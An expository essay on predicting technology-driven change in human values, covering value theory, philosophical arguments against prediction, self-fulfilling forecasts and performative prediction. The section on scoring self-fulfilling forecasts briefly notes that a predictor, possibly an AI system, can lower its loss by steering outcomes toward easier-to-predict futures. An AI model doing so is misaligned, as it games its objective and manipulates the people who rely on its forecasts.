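# Predicting how new technologies and choices change human values, and whether advanced AI could do it better

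## What it means to predict a change in values

New technologies, and large personal or political choices, can change what people care about as well as what they are able to do. When the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands around 1963, the public norm was still a conservative sexual morality, but it became far more permissive over the following decades. Mechanical ventilators and transplant surgery led to the notion of brain death, and with it to new norms for treating people close to dying. Philosophers of technology use the term *techno-moral change* for changes in moral beliefs and practices that technology brings about. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) more cautiously treats the causal link in such cases as a claim that an explanation must justify.

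Much thinking about the future leaves out changes in values. Danaher observes in *Axiological Futurism* that people study climate change or advanced AI because of values they hold, but often assume those values will stay roughly the same while the technology changes enormously. If that assumption is wrong, a society that plans the next half-century around its present values may be planning for people with different ones.

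### Values, beliefs and behaviour

A *value* is something that a person or society treats as worth wanting or protecting for its own sake. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists further features, two of which are important for forecasting. First, values apply across situations. Honesty, for example, matters in work, sport and family, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object or act. Second, people rank their values, so two people with the same values may still choose differently. *Value change* is therefore any lasting change in what people value or in how they rank their values. Someone who has always cared about both privacy and convenience, but now puts convenience first, has undergone value change even though they still hold the same values.

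Danaher distinguishes changes in a society's list of goods, in how it ranks them, and in which beings' interests count. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, adds a kind of change that is harder to notice, called refinement. For example, Clara first thinks that honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later comes to think that it also rules out deceiving people by other means. If a survey asked her whether honesty matters to her, she would answer "yes" both times.

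Theories of value differ on what kinds of change are possible. Schwartz derives ten basic values from universal human needs. Van de Poel points out that, on this account, no new values can appear and only the relative importance of the ten can change. A forecaster who uses Schwartz's list therefore cannot predict a new value. Sociologists who treat values as shared cultural resources, by contrast, allow for new values and for changes in what existing values mean.

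The phrase "for its own sake" can also be disputed. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that every end is provisional and is also a means to some further end. They define values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and that a society shares to some extent. Dewey still accepted the distinction between ends and means for analysis, and forecasters can hardly do without it, because a change in factual belief can look exactly like a change in values.

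Ammann gives the example of a person who likes chocolate and wants a yellow box because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it, but they like chocolate as much as before. A person's values can be thought of as a rule that turns beliefs about the facts into preferences, and a value change alters that rule rather than the beliefs fed into it. To check whether values have changed, we can ask whether the preference would still differ if the facts were held fixed. This is hard to do with the pill, because it made sex outside marriage much less likely to end in pregnancy, and some of the people who stopped objecting to such sex may have stopped for that reason alone.

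The test doesn't settle every case. Garry, another of Ammann's characters, sets out to love poetry and succeeds. He may have acquired a new value, or he may have found another way to get pleasure, which he already valued. A theorist who always chooses the second explanation can explain away any change in values, but the values that remain are too general to help much in predicting what people will want next.

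Behaviour can also differ from values. Ammann does not count obedience at gunpoint as a change of values, and social pressure can similarly make people comply without changing what they value. Van de Poel takes an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, female genital cutting is widespread, yet surveys find low support for it. Bicchieri calls the mechanism pluralistic ignorance. Each person believes that the others follow the norm and think everyone ought to, and because the subject is taboo, nobody finds out how many neighbours privately object. If people learned what the others thought, such a practice could collapse within a few years without any change in private values. In Yemen, by contrast, support was higher than prevalence, at 41% against 22.6%.

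Survey answers can also change when values do not. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a widely used set of four items that asks people to choose among goals for their country. It classifies them as materialists, who put economic and physical security first, or postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. One of the items is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites a study that replaced it with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of materialists changed substantially. The prices item produces more materialists when inflation is high, and the jobs item does when unemployment is high. Surveys repeated over a decade of high inflation could therefore show a "shift to materialism" that mostly reflected rising prices.

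### Drift and endorsement

*Value drift* is value change that nobody chose and that the people affected did not examine. The historian of bioethics Robert Baker compares how attitudes to children born outside marriage changed in Britain and the United States, which comes close to a natural experiment. Danaher discusses the comparison in a blog essay, *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020). In Britain, a group campaigned for and won legal protection for these children. The United States had no concerted campaign, and the stigma wore away as a side effect of easier divorce, contraception, changing attitudes to sex and the fame of people such as Marilyn Monroe, whose mother was unmarried. Baker calls the American case moral drift. Danaher dislikes the word because biologists contrast drift with natural selection, which is not intentional either, but the difference between a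 change that people aimed at and one that merely happened to them is still clear.

Values can drift without getting worse. An *endorsed change* is a change in values that the person would approve of after informed reflection, and an unendorsed change is one they would not. Many Americans who never thought about illegitimacy would, on reflection, be glad that the stigma has gone. Their values drifted, but the change is still an endorsed one. People also sometimes deliberately choose a change that they would have refused had they known more.

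The test of informed reflection has a history in philosophy. Some philosophers locate a person's real values in second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want a cigarette. Van de Poel argues that second-order desires can themselves be unethical, and that anyone who specifies the "ideal" conditions for reflection must rely on values to do so. Informed reflection is therefore useful for filtering values, but it isn't value-neutral.

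### Prediction and judgement

Suppose somebody has to decide whether to take option *a*, such as licensing a drug, releasing a product or having a child. The first step is to predict what values *V* people will hold given *a*. The second is to judge, by some standard *S*, whether a world with *V* is better than the world without it. This *standard of judgement* is the set of values by which someone calls the change good or bad, such as the values people held before the change or those they hold afterwards.

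The first step does not settle the choice of *S*. *Choosing for changing selves I* uses the example of parenthood. A person who expects that having a child would change what they care about has to decide whether their present or later values should govern the choice, and even a perfect forecast of the later values would not answer that question.

A mistake in predicting a change in values neither causes nor reveals a mistake in judging whether the change is good. A Dutch bishop in 1960 might have foreseen the sexual revolution in detail and thought it a catastrophe, but his foresight would be no evidence that he judged it well. A liberal who would have welcomed it might not have seen it coming, even if that judgement was sound. A good decision usually needs both steps to be right, and somebody who is right seven times in ten at each, with unrelated errors, gets both right only about half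 the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Van de Poel describes explanations and evaluations of a value change as "relatively independent". Someone can accept an account of why Dutch sexual morality changed and still welcome the change, deplore it or find it morally irrelevant. But the independence is only relative, because the reasons that moved people may count for something in the evaluation. If they dropped a norm because they learned that it rested on a falsehood, that is a reason to favor the change, whereas merely tiring of the norm would not be. Van de Poel also allows for uncertainty about how to evaluate a change, since a technology may create experiences that nobody has had before and that nobody yet knows how to weigh.

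The split raises three questions. The first is whether humans can predict *V* well enough for the prediction to be useful. The second is whether AI systems could do it better, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, debated in 2018. The third is whether a change is easier to judge once its effects are known. This last question matters in practice because of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unclear and hardest to steer once they are clear.

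### Trend forecasts and conditional forecasts

"Predicting a change in values" can mean either of two tasks. In a hypothetical case, 60% of a population supports a norm today, and a technology may or may not spread over the next twenty years.

| | Support for the norm |
|---|---|
| Today | 60% |
| In twenty years, without the technology | 55% |
| In twenty years, with the technology | 45% |

A *trend forecast* predicts where values will be at a given date, whatever the cause. If the technology spreads, the correct trend forecast is 45%, a fall of 15 points. A *conditional forecast* predicts how values would differ if a technology or choice were adopted, compared with if it were not. Support would be 45% with the technology and 55% without it, so the correct conditional forecast is a fall of 10 points. The other 5 points would be lost even without the technology. A legislature that attributes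 all 15 points to the technology overstates its effect by half.

Forecasting a trend also requires predicting whether the technology will be adopted. If it has a probability *p* of spreading, expected support in twenty years is 55 − 10*p* per cent, or 50% when *p* is 0.5. A forecaster who understands the technology's moral effects perfectly can therefore still get the trend wrong by misjudging demand for it.

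The reverse failure is worse because the survey results don't reveal it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the technology has no effect and that support is falling by 15 points for other reasons. Twenty years later support is at 45%, as predicted, but the forecaster is wrong about the technology's effect by 10 points. Detecting that error requires knowing what would have happened without the technology, which researchers can only estimate from places that adopted it later or from some other comparison. A good record on trends is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting how adoption would change values, which is what matters to anybody deciding whether to adopt.

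Some of the change in values that followed the contraceptive pill would probably have happened without it. Van de Poel reports evidence that personal values in the Netherlands had already begun to shift before the pill arrived, although the public norm had not. But subtracting this background trend would not leave a fixed "pill effect", since on his account the earlier shift was partly what allowed the pill to matter. Condoms had existed for centuries without a comparable revolution. The 10 points in the example are likewise the effect of one technology on one population at one time, and the same device might have no effect on a society whose values were not already changing.

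Both kinds of forecast can be *reflexive forecasts*, meaning that publishing or using them changes what they predict. Danaher gives the example of a "post-privacy" society. People who like the idea can cite the forecast to argue for looser privacy norms, and people who hate it can organise against those norms.

### Measuring values

The 60% in the example depends on an unstated choice of measuring instrument. In practice, a forecast of *V* is a forecast of what some instrument will record.

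Repeated surveys are the most common way to measure a change in values. Researchers often use the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, to score forecasts of opinion. These surveys use the same questions with a new sample each time, so they show how a population's views change but not whose views changed. Support can fall from 60% to 55% without anyone changing their mind if older supporters die and younger sceptics take their place. Inglehart thought most value change happens this way because people form their values before adulthood, but van de Poel cites studies that found adults' values changed after migration, education or a financial crisis.

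Survey questions also tend to be about particular issues, and Schwartz warns against inferring values from the answers, because a single opinion may stem from several different values. A respondent who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded or belong to an intolerant fringe that fears the government.

Schwartz designed his own scales to measure the values beneath people's opinions. On the longer one, people rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives. For the European Social Survey, he proposed a version with 21 short portraits, such as a person who wants a lot of money and expensive things, or one who likes to think up new ideas. Respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Their answers are used to score the ten basic values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values such as achievement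 and power support each other, while achievement and benevolence conflict. He reports finding the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries.

Because some people rate nearly everything as important, Schwartz recommends correcting for each respondent's average answer. The corrected scores are therefore relative, and would not show a whole population coming to care more about everything. They would also miss Clara's refinement of honesty, and any value outside the ten. People may also claim values they don't hold, but Schwartz has some evidence against this. The scores relate in the expected ways to voting, religious observance and choice of occupation, and in Finland and Israel people who were keen to look good did not report stronger values. Still, two instruments built on the same theory can rank the same people rather differently. Among Israeli students, scores from the long scale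 and from the portraits correlated at 0.67 for security but only at 0.44 for conformity.

Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it is also harder to interpret. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence all at once, while sacrificing some pleasure and independence, and researchers can't separate these values using attendance figures. Similarly, about 40% of Dutch women were taking the pill by 1976, but Van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality, since a woman could take it for medical reasons, and it was less taboo than a condom because it had no direct connection with the act of sex.

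## Arguments that changes in values cannot be predicted

Better data or methods might fix some failures in forecasting values, but some philosophers and economists have argued that other obstacles to prediction would remain however good both became. Most of them wrote about history, technology or the economy, and their arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to values.

### Popper on future discoveries

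The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued against *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that social science can foretell where a society is heading. Marxism was one of his examples. He thought that the main text of *The Poverty of Historicism* had only shown historicism to be a poor method. In the 1957 preface, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to refute it "for strictly logical reasons":

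1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who could say today exactly what a chemist will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. The first premise applies fairly well to values, since hormone research led to the contraceptive pill and resuscitation research led to the ventilator.

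But the second premise is only convincing for the content of a discovery. In 1950, someone could have expected a reliable contraceptive within a generation without knowing which hormones it would contain. A forecast of sexual morality depends much more on women being able to prevent pregnancy themselves than on the hormones, and a forecaster can describe that ability before anyone knows how to achieve it.

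The conclusion is also too broad, because the premises support only the claim that nobody can predict history so far as it depends on discoveries not yet made. A legislature deciding whether to license an existing drug mostly needs to know how people will respond to it. Later discoveries may make the forecast wrong, but some of them would have the same effect whether or not the legislature licensed the drug. Suppose a forecaster expects support for a norm to be 45% with the drug and 55% without it, and an unforeseen discovery then lowers both figures by 8 points. The forecast level of support is 8 points too high, but the drug still reduces support by 10 points, as predicted.

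Popper accepted that a social theory can rule out some outcomes, but he denied that it can narrow them down to one. Forecasters who give probabilities don't need to do that.

### MacIntyre on new concepts

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument about ideas in *After Virtue* (1981). It belongs to a critique of the human sciences that he developed over decades, and which Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, traces back to the British New Left. The argument runs roughly as follows:

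1. To predict that somebody will invent a radically new concept, a forecaster has to say what the concept is.
2. Anyone who can say what it is already has the concept.
3. Therefore the forecaster has invented the concept instead of predicting its invention.

Suppose a doctor in 1930 had predicted that hospitals would one day declare people dead while their hearts were still beating, because their brains had irreversibly stopped working. By making that prediction, she would have invented the concept of brain death. But she would also have been predicting that doctors, courts and families would accept it, and she could have had the concept and still been wrong about whether they would. MacIntyre's argument applies to the invention of a moral concept, not its spread. A few people may hold an idea long before most others hear of it, and a forecaster can ask whether it will spread.

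Many changes in values involve no new concept. A person who starts to value convenience more than privacy already understood both, and Americans did not need a new idea to stop stigmatising children born outside marriage.

The first premise is also too strict if a vague prediction is enough. Our doctor could have said that machines that keep people breathing would force hospitals to rethink when a patient counts as dead, without saying what they would decide. That warning would have been useful, but nobody could have put the new criterion into a questionnaire or estimated how many people would accept it.

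### Collingridge on knowing too late

David Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), concerns timing:

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is new, people can change it but do not know its effects.
3. Once they know its effects, they can no longer easily change it.
4. Therefore people cannot control the technology effectively either early or late.

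Technologies become hard to change partly because other technologies come to depend on them. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. A change in values can also be hard to reverse because people who grew up with the technology may like the values it gave them, and so not want to reverse the change even if doing so would be easy.

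The dilemma cannot prove that early prediction is poor, because its second premise assumes this. Both premises about timing are also matters of degree. Suppose the chance that people recognise a harm rises steadily from 0 to 1 over twenty years, while the chance that they can still correct it falls steadily from 1 to 0. If the two are independent, the chance that people recognise the harm while they can still correct it peaks after ten years at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If better forecasting raises the initial chance of recognition to 30%, and that chance still rises steadily to 1 over the twenty years, the peak comes after about six years, at 36%. Forecasting can therefore help considerably even if it usually misses the harm at the start.

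One response is to improve early knowledge, as moral scenarios are meant to do. Collingridge instead favoured technologies that are easy to correct, so that less depends on the forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Popper, MacIntyre and Collingridge mostly worried about what a forecaster can know. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had a different worry, about what happens once people hear the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject, report that he argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone:

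1. People react to an authoritative forecast about their society.
2. Their reaction influences the outcome that the forecaster predicted.
3. Therefore the published forecast is invalid.

Popper later called this influence the "Oedipus effect". It can make a prediction come true or make it fail. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Bank depositors are trackers, because each wants to withdraw their money if the others are going to, so a forecast of a bank run can cause one. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, so a forecast that one road will be clear can fill it with cars.

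People also follow what they think others believe in cases of pluralistic ignorance, such as female genital cutting, where they privately oppose a practice but continue it because they wrongly think most others support it. If a trusted forecaster announced that such a practice was about to disappear, the announcement alone might end it.

Morgenstern's argument seems to lead to an infinite regress. The forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes an adjusted forecast, people react to that one, and so on. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a forecaster of prices can, in principle, escape this regress. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed the same that year for polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

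Let *p* be the published forecast of support for a norm, and *R*(*p*) the support that results after people react to the forecast, both measured from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of *R*. The gap *R*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast would come true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

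Suppose that publishing a forecast of *p* moves support to 0.40 + 0.30*p*. A forecaster who publishes 50% will see support of 55%. Publishing 55% would have produced 56.5%, and publishing 56.5% would have produced 56.95%. The forecaster can find the figure that comes true when published, without this trial and error, by solving *p* = 0.40 + 0.30*p*, which gives 0.40/0.70, or about 57%.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought that correct public prediction depended on the series of adjusted forecasts converging. Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) describes this as a tempting mistake. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *p* always moves support to 1 − *p*. A forecast of 60% produces 40%, and a forecast of 40% produces 60%, so the adjustments never converge, but a forecast of 50% is correct. Morgenstern's premises can therefore both be true while his conclusion is false.

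### When the reply fails

The reply works only if people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast, and one powerful decision-maker can break that condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always keeps infections low. Every forecast is then wrong, because the government responds to any forecast above 50% by preventing the infections, and at 50% or less it does nothing and infections soar.

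The paper's solution is to publish two forecasts, one of infections with distancing and one of infections without it. Both can be correct whatever the government decides. A forecaster could do the same for a legislature that bans any technology expected to undermine a norm, by estimating support for the norm with and without the ban. Such conditional forecasts are also more useful for making the decision. But they remove the problem only if publishing them affects the outcome solely through the decision. If people also change their minds because they read that others are changing theirs, publishing the forecasts can still alter the outcomes they predict.

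Opinion in a large population usually changes less abruptly than a government's decision, because different people react at different points. *R* is still not strictly continuous, since supporters come in whole numbers, but in a population of a million, rounding to whole people would make the forecast wrong by only about one person.

A more serious difficulty is that a correct forecast may exist but be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the forecaster in our example publishes 57%, but people trust forecasts less than expected and support moves to only 0.40 + 0.15*p*. Support ends up at about 49%, and the correct forecast would have been 47%. Even the direction of the reaction can be uncertain. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute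 whether early leaders in elections usually extend their lead or lose some of it, and the answer may depend on the country and the kind of election. People forecasting values have no comparable series of repeated contests from which to estimate *R*.

A correct public prediction is also less certain to exist in more complicated models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy whose participants trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

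A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts even if it is kept secret, because a government might act on it. A secret forecast that nobody acts on would avoid this problem but would not be much use.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

Some reactions have more than one fixed point. Suppose that people follow a norm mainly when they expect others to, so that support responds to the forecast like this, with straight lines between the points from 40% to 60%:

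| Published forecast | Resulting support |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 20% |
| 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% or more | 80% |

The forecaster could publish 20%, 50% or 80%, and any of these forecasts would be exactly right. The choice helps determine whether the norm nearly disappears or becomes dominant, so the forecaster needs a reason other than accuracy for making it. In Palacio-Vera's most extreme case, where everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, any forecast would come true.

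A scoring system may favour one of these futures for no good reason. Suppose the forecaster treats *p* as the probability that each respondent will support the norm, and is penalised by the squared error. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at either 20% or 80%. The forecaster scores better if society is nearly unanimous, because people's answers are then easier to predict. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor, which could be an AI system, can in principle lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. The paper proposes giving a set of answers instead of one, and includes a version that treats all the self-fulfilling answers even-handedly.

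Another approach is to stop the forecaster from optimising over the fixed points. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the forecaster repeatedly adjusts the forecast to fit the last outcome, treating that outcome as given. This leads to honest forecasts, but the fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, so a small difference in the first guess can decide what happens to the norm without anyone aiming at that result. In the table, a forecaster who starts at 45% ends at 20%, and one who starts at 55% ends at 80%.

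### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call reflexive predictions *performative*. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their framework, a model has adjustable parameters θ, and using the model produces data with a distribution *D*(θ). A loss function ℓ measures the model's errors. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

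θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with the data *Z* drawn from *D*(θ*).

A model is stable if, once it is in use and people have reacted to it, no other model would fit the resulting data better. In our example, the model is the single number *p*, and the stable point under squared error is the self-consistent forecast of 57%.

One way to look for a stable point is to use a model, collect the data that result, retrain the model on them and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the least by which the loss must curve upwards, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. For a single number and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In our example, support changes by 0.30 times the change in the forecast,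 so ε is 0.30 and each round removes at least 70% of the remaining error. When the response is 1 − *p*, ε is exactly 1, so the condition fails, which is why the forecasts went back and forth. In the table above, support rises three times as fast as the forecast between 40% and 60%, so the condition also fails and the forecasts move away from 50%.

Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) cite a similar result from economics. In a class of coordination games, an equilibrium is stable only if a change in the outcome people expect changes the actual outcome by a smaller amount.

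A stable forecast does not always have the lowest possible error. In the earlier example, support is 0.40 + 0.30*p* when the published forecast is *p*, and the forecaster is scored by squared error on each respondent's answer. Publishing the stable forecast of 57.1% gives an expected loss of 0.2449. Publishing 62.5% moves support to 58.75% and gives an expected loss of 0.2438. The second forecast is wrong by almost 4 points but scores slightly better, because it pushes people further from an even split. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, or fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, or moving the world to where the forecaster's errors are smaller.

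But stable forecasts can perform badly too. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable points settle on the one with the greatest loss.

Later work has weakened the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning procedure converges to stability if its average loss, over many rounds, approaches or beats that of the best fixed model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the need for a continuous reaction by letting the forecaster randomise. Suppose an event happens only if its published probability is below 50%. The forecaster can publish 50% half the time and a number just below it the other half. The event then happens half the time, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo also shows how a forecaster can learn such a rule from data,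 but warns that the forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster who always says "about 50%" can be right on average but tell people almost nothing.

These guarantees help a platform that makes millions of predictions and soon sees how people react. They help much less with predicting changes in a society's values. The Netherlands had one sexual revolution, over decades, and no forecaster could rerun it to see how the Dutch would have reacted to a different forecast. By the time someone had collected enough data to learn *R*, people's values would have changed, and *R* probably would have too.

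### Impossible, difficult and still open

Only some of these arguments identify something that nobody can predict, and none of them rules out every forecast of values.

| Argument | Impossible to forecast | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | The detailed content of a discovery that nobody has made | Responses to existing technologies, or to ones that people can describe by what they do |
| MacIntyre | The invention of a radically new moral concept, described in full | The spread of existing concepts, and changes in how people rank values |
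| Collingridge | Nothing in principle, though early forecasts are hard | Early warnings, and estimates of probability |
| Morgenstern | An outcome, by a single published number, if the reaction leaves no fixed point | Forecasts conditional on a decision, and forecasts that allow for people's reaction |

The time horizon matters most for Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments, because unforeseeable discoveries and concepts accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 2% chance of one that would upset forecasts about a particular value. The chance of avoiding one is about 90% over five years (0.98⁵) and about 36% over fifty. Forecasters can respond by giving wider ranges for later dates, and those ranges can be well calibrated even if nobody can name the discovery that would make them necessary. The real annual chance can't be worked out by logic alone and probably differs from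 one value to another, so forecasters would have to estimate it from how often such surprises have upset past forecasts.

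## Models and scenarios of how technology changes morality

Some philosophers of technology have tried to anticipate systematically how technologies we can already describe will change people's values. They have classified the ways past technologies changed morality, mapped the values people might come to hold, and written scenarios about particular inventions.

### Six mechanisms

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) sort past and present cases into six mechanisms. Two concern people's decisions, three their relationships, and one how they perceive the world. They do not claim that the list is complete or that technology alone determines what happens.

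Technology usually gives people new options. Mechanical ventilators led to the notion of brain death, and they also preserved organs that would otherwise have been lost. Doctors then had to ask whether they were allowed to keep a body alive for a transplant. Most ethicists concluded that they were, preferably with the patient's prior consent. A new option can also take away an excuse. Nobody expected people to answer a wired telephone while they were out, but people with mobile phones may have to explain why they didn't pick up.

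Technology also changes the drawbacks of options that people already had. Contraception cut a couple's risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%, on estimates that Danaher and Sætra cite, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened. Sometimes people discover the drawbacks only later. The benefits of cars and planes were obvious at once, but people began to ask whether frequent long-haul holidays were wrong only after they learned about the damage to the climate. Popper's argument about future discoveries applies to cases like this. Danaher and Sætra suggest, as a hypothesis to explore, that technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice while increasing its long-term ones.

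Transport and communications let people form new relationships. For example, a gay teenager in a conservative village could move to a city with a large gay community. People who deal with distant strangers also have to work out what they owe those strangers, and often end up applying the same moral rules to them as to their neighbours.

Technology changes what people in existing relationships expect of each other. The economist Jeremy Greenwood found that washing machines, microwaves and ready meals greatly reduced the time spent on housework, most of which women did. More women could then consider a career, and people began to expect them to have one. Other scholars reply that washing machines made people expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing and stayed at home. Danaher and Sætra do not take sides, because expectations changed on either account. But the two accounts have nearly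 opposite implications for women's paid work, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted that the machines would change expectations and still been wrong about whether they would lead more women to take jobs.

Technology can also shift the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers, who held most of the power in a sale until about 2000. Customers in the showroom knew little about prices, and salespeople often lied to them and invented reasons to buy that day. Salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone.

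Finally, technology changes what people perceive. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that ultrasound images made a fetus look like a separate being and a possible patient. The images probably strengthened the views of people who already thought the fetus deserved protection. Other people may have come to see a patient whose suffering could be prevented, if necessary by ending the pregnancy. The same images could therefore push people further apart, and a survey that reported only average opinion might show no change.

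The six mechanisms work well as a checklist. A smartphone with social media involves all of them, and someone who goes through the list will probably notice effects they would otherwise have missed. But Danaher and Sætra give no rule for deciding which mechanism will be strongest, and they say the moral effects of new options and new perceptions are hard to predict.

### Second-order effects

Danaher and Sætra use the term "second-order effect" for a moral change in one area that causes a moral change in another. Their main example comes from the economist Marina Adshade. Contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage. More unmarried couples then had sex, and some used no contraception or their contraception failed, so more unmarried women had children. As this became more common, it became more acceptable.

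Whether contraception raises or lowers the number of births outside marriage depends on how far the taboo against unmarried sex weakens. A forecaster who considered only contraception's direct effect would have expected fewer such births. Suppose 100 unmarried couples have sex without contraception, and 85 of the women become pregnant within a year. If contraception then becomes available and 90% of couples use it, with a 5% risk of pregnancy, the average risk falls to 13% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 85%).

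| Unmarried couples having sex | Pregnancies in a year |
|---|---|
| 100, before contraception | 85 |
| 400, after contraception | 52 |
| 1,000, after contraception | 130 |

With these invented numbers, which leave out abortion and couples who marry before the birth, pregnancies rise only if the number of couples grows by a factor of more than about 6.5. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of the first-order effect to predict even the direction of the second-order effect, and the six mechanisms don't include sizes.

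Longer chains of effects are even harder to predict. In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) retell the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. In his account, the stirrup steadied riders enough to make mounted knights decisive in battle. Knights needed estates to support them, and the feudal system that provided those estates brought its own norms of hierarchy, property and chivalry. Critics think White overstated the stirrup's role. Since scholars still disagree about the later links in the chain centuries afterwards, people who saw the first stirrups in use had little chance of foreseeing them.

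### New values for new problems

Van de Poel and Kudina try to explain when a society will need a new value. They think of values as tools for evaluating situations, so they expect people to change their values when the existing ones are inadequate. When a situation unsettles people, they apply the values they already have, but they also react to it directly, before any reflection. If the reaction conflicts with those values, they start what Dewey called an inquiry, which can end in three ways.

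One possibility is that people reinterpret a value only for the case at hand. When Google tested Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, people felt uneasy about others wearing it at dinner, whether or not it was recording. The usual idea of privacy as control over information did not fully cover this unease. People worked out more specific ideas of privacy for Glass, but their general understanding of the value stayed the same.

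In other cases, the reinterpretation spreads. Van de Poel and Kudina suggest that the early internet favoured remembering and storing everything. Then some people began to suffer for it, including a teacher who lost a job over an old Facebook photo with bottles of alcohol. At first people objected only to particular incidents, but court cases against Google around 2014 helped establish a general "right to be forgotten".

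The third possibility is that a new value emerges. Sustainability emerged around the 1980s, when people needed a way to deal with conflicts between economic growth and the environment. A more recent example is explainability, which people began to demand of AI systems whose workings they could not understand.

With this theory, forecasters can ask what problems a technology will create that people's present values handle badly, rather than guess at future values directly. The theory is much less helpful for predicting what people will do about those problems. Google Glass and the right to be forgotten both began with unease that existing values did not cover. Van de Poel and Kudina classify them differently because one reinterpretation spread and the other did not, which nobody could know until afterwards. The theory would need a way to predict which reinterpretations will spread.

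Van de Poel and two colleagues studied the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. They argue that existing accounts do not fully explain why such technologies disrupt morality, and that any explanation must also consider how unsure people are about what is right when a technology arrives.

### Mapping the values people could hold

Danaher proposes a broader project called *axiological futurism*, the systematic study of how human values could change. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad, whose interests count, how these things rank, and whether people should maximise what is good or, for example, protect it. He calls the set of all possible axiologies *axiological possibility space*.

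Part of the space of possible moral views is easy to draw. A society can rate equality of opportunity and equality of outcome each as high or low, which gives four possible views of equality. But the whole space is enormous. Schwartz's ten basic values alone can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways (10!), even without allowing for ties, new values or disagreement about whose interests count.

Danaher suggests narrowing the possibilities by studying what has caused values to change in the past. He recommends historical studies, comparisons between cultures, psychological experiments and computer models. He wants groups from several disciplines to do this work, because authors working alone tend to consider one technology and reach one conclusion about it.

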